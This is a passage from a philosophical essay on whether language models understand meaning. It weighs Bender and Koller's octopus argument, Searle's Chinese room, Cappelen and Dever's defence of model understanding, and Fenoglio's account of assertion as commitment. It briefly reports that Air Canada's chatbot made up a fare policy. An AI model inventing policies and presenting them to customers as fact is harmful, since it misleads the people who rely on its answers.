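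### Pictures and feedback

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone. They agreed that a model might learn something about meaning from text paired with pictures, or from conversations with some record of whether the listener understood. The pairing is essential. They imagined a model that had read a great deal of English and separately seen a huge collection of photographs without captions, and thought it would have no way to answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

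Bender and Koller made a similar point about computer code. They argued that the meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, and that training on the text of programs alone does not involve running them. Critics pointed out that public code contains tests that specify the expected output. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

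Many current systems get both kinds of help. They process images as well as text, and van Duijn and colleagues explain that agents built on them act, observe the results and can adapt through reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent writes a program that adds one to a number, enters 3 and gets 4. It has observed part of the relation that was missing from the text. The result doesn't depend on a human rater's approval, so this feedback also supports Mollo and Millière's argument, at least for states that concern code.

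In her 2026 lecture, Bender still said that the only input to language models is form, and used GPT-3 as her example. This was true of GPT-3, but it isn't true of a model that learns from captioned photographs or from running its own programs. So even if the octopus argument is sound, it doesn't apply to such models.

None of this would move Searle, because the operator could do the arithmetic for the pictures and the feedback too.

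### Three views of what the models show

Bender thinks language models produce fluent text without understanding it. In 2021 she and her colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot", because it stitches together pieces of language without reference to what they mean. In her 2024 slides she called it "obvious" that these models don't understand. She sees using language as a joint activity in which people work out one another's intentions, and she thinks a reader who finds sense in a chatbot's reply supplies all of that sense, as A did with the octopus's replies.

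If she is right, language models are real examples of Searle's room. But they confirm his argument only if we have a reason besides the argument itself to think that they don't understand. Someone who believes this because of the argument can't then use the models as evidence for it.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT understands language and has beliefs and desires. One section is titled "Why You Should Ignore the Octopus and Searle's Chinese Room". They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. Critics reply that it is just predicting text. Cappelen and Dever compare this to saying that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton, which is true of its material but doesn't make it worthless. They say that to justify the "just", a critic would have to explain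 everything the model does without mentioning understanding, which nobody knows how to do. Wright also rejects Searle's argument, claiming in Nonzero that language models are fatal to it.

Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating a model's blunders as proof that it has no mind, since children say bizarre things too. But they admit it is just as tempting to treat perfect performance as a sign of a rich mental life. Their opponents can therefore ask why a correct answer about Paris should count as an observation of understanding rather than just of a correct answer.

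A third view is that how well language models perform is irrelevant to whether they mean what they say. Searle was committed to this in 1980, because he denied that the room understood Chinese even if its answers were perfect. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar position for a different reason. He argues that to make an assertion is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold you to. In his view, only the human in a conversation with a chatbot does this, however capable the chatbot becomes, and no behaviour could show otherwise. In 2024, for example, Air Canada had to honour a fare policy that its chatbot had made up, because the airline was answerable for the promise rather than the chatbot.

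Fenoglio's account of responsibility is good, but a speaker can understand words without being responsible for what she says. A two-year-old may know what "hamburger" means, even though nobody holds her to her promises. Fenoglio treats the question of whether models understand as secondary, so his argument does not affect Searle's conclusion about understanding.

The three views differ on whether what a system does can be evidence that it understands. Cappelen and Dever accept that it can. Fenoglio rejects the parallel claim that what a system does can be evidence that it takes part in language. Bender's position is less stable. She and Koller used GPT-2's useless advice about the bear as evidence that it didn't know what the words meant. By that reasoning, good advice should be at least some evidence that a system does understand.
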